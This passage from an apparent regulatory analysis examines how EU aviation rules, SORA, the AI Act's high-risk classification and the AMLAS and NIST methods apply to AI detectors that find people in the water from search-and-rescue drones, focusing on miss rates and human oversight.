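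EASA has since developed guidance, though much of it is still only proposed. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third AI Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

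In EASA's scheme, a drone that only alerts an operator would be Level 1, where AI supports a person's analysis or decisions. A drone that drops a float after a countdown unless the operator objects would probably be Level 2, which covers automatic actions under human oversight. One that acts with little or no chance for a human to intervene would be Level 3. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

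This guidance could cover people the detector misses. It calls for evidence that a system performs its intended function within a declared operational domain, and for monitoring after deployment. If the applicant declares that the intended function is finding people, the evidence includes the miss rate. But EASA links that evidence to an aviation safety assessment, which normally deals with crashes and collisions. An applicant could treat the detector as payload and submit evidence only about the aircraft.

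The coastguard in this example may not have to follow EASA's rules. The EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, excludes aircraft carrying out search and rescue or coastguard work for a public authority under a member state's control, unless that state chooses to apply it. National rules govern excluded flights. The exclusion wouldn't normally cover a cruise line that operates its own drone.

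The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for assessing drone flights that need individual authorisation. The operator uses the drone's size and speed and the number of people below to estimate the risk to people on the ground, then estimates the risk of meeting other aircraft. These two estimates determine how much evidence of safe operation the authority expects.

SORA covers only the danger that the drone causes. A flight with a broken camera would satisfy it if the drone stayed on course and landed safely, even if it flew over swimmers without detecting them. Open sea counts as a low-risk area because few people are there, but a search drone deliberately flies to a person in the water. The assessment for a float drop should therefore count that person as someone under the drone. EU rules prohibit dropping anything in the "open" category, which needs no authorisation,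 so a private operator would need permission for the drop.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and it is unsettled whether a rescue drone's detector is one. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk under the product laws listed in Annex I or because of the uses listed in Annex III.

The Annex I route covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. It now includes any component whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety, or whose failure endangers them. A detector that looks for drowning people seems to fit the first part. But the definition also refers to a safety function "for that product",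 which could mean only functions that make the drone itself safe, such as avoiding collisions. It is also debatable whether a missed detection "endangers" someone who was already drowning, although the argument is stronger if the miss leads the crew to move a boat away.

Even if the detector qualified, Articles 13 and 15 might not apply to it directly. Annex I lists unmanned aircraft and their parts in Section B, and only a few articles of the amended Act apply directly to products in that section. The main requirements apply to those products through aviation law, and the European Commission must take them into account when it writes that law. Detection software on a separate computer ashore might not count as part of the aircraft, in which case Annex III would matter more.

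Two points in Annex III come close to this use. One of them, point 7(d), covers systems that detect people for migration and border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude systems that detect people in distress at sea exclusively to coordinate search and rescue. The word "exclusively" matters because many coastguards also patrol borders. If the drone's alerts also direct officers to intercept migrants' boats, the system falls under point 7(d), regardless of its camera and detector. A disclaimer may not help a maker that advertises both uses because, according to the newsletter GeoAI and the Law, the draft requires any limit on use to be clear and consistent across all of the maker's materials.

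Point 5(d) is harder to apply. It covers AI used to dispatch emergency first response services or set priorities for them, and the European Commission says that these services may include search-and-rescue organisations. A system that alerts responders falls under this point only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send them. Two of the draft's examples point in different directions:

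| Example in the draft | Classification | How the drone resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that predicts the course of a wildfire and recommends where to send staff | High-risk | The drone ranks alarms by urgency or recommends sending a boat |
| A commander's display that combines data from responders, robots and drones on where casualties are | Exempt, because it presents facts without evaluating them for triage | The drone shows a picture and a position |

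The alerting drone is closer to the commander's display, but its detector determines which pictures the operator sees rather than simply arranging known facts. GeoAI and the Law reports another example that favours the drone, in which search-and-rescue software that finds people in vast uninhabited areas is not high-risk. Adding an operator wouldn't settle the matter, since under the draft human involvement doesn't by itself change the classification. An automatic float drop would be harder to describe as preparatory work, but it is unclear whether releasing a float counts as dispatching an emergency service.

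The draft can't settle these questions. Its general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

If the system is high-risk, the Act covers the danger of missing someone. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Article 13 requires instructions that state the expected accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it, which for this drone would include whitecaps and glare. Neither article sets a maximum miss rate or specifies how to measure a detector's accuracy. A maker could try to comply by publishing the average precision, which doesn't give the miss rate at the alarm threshold. Argüello Ron and colleagues argue that these disclosures are useful only if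 they include calibration and emission coverage as well as accuracy.

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. A maker that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives makers a reason to put off improving an older detector, because the change could trigger a full assessment.

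### AMLAS and NIST AI 800-3

AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, is the closest match to the safety case above. Its six stages cover the scope of the assurance, the model's safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. At each stage, the team produces evidence and an argument that links that evidence to the safety of the whole system.

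For the drone, the team would start from the requirement that the search reach a POD of 0.85 and derive from it the detector's required detection rate of 92% per pass. It would then have to show that the training data includes enough people without life jackets in all the stated light and sea conditions. AMLAS covers missed people if the team identifies a miss as a hazard at the start. If the team lists only crashes and falling floats as hazards, it could complete every stage without measuring the miss rate. AMLAS is also voluntary, and the team sets the limits itself.

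In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), which covers the statistics of AI test results. It is relevant to the quality of the evidence for a claimed miss rate, but not to how many misses are acceptable or whether the drone flies safely. Argüello Ron and colleagues cite it in support of reporting accuracy, calibration, emission coverage and the behaviour of conformal sets together. They also recommend adjusting the conformal method as results come in, but this is rarely possible for a search drone because its operators seldom find out whom it missed.
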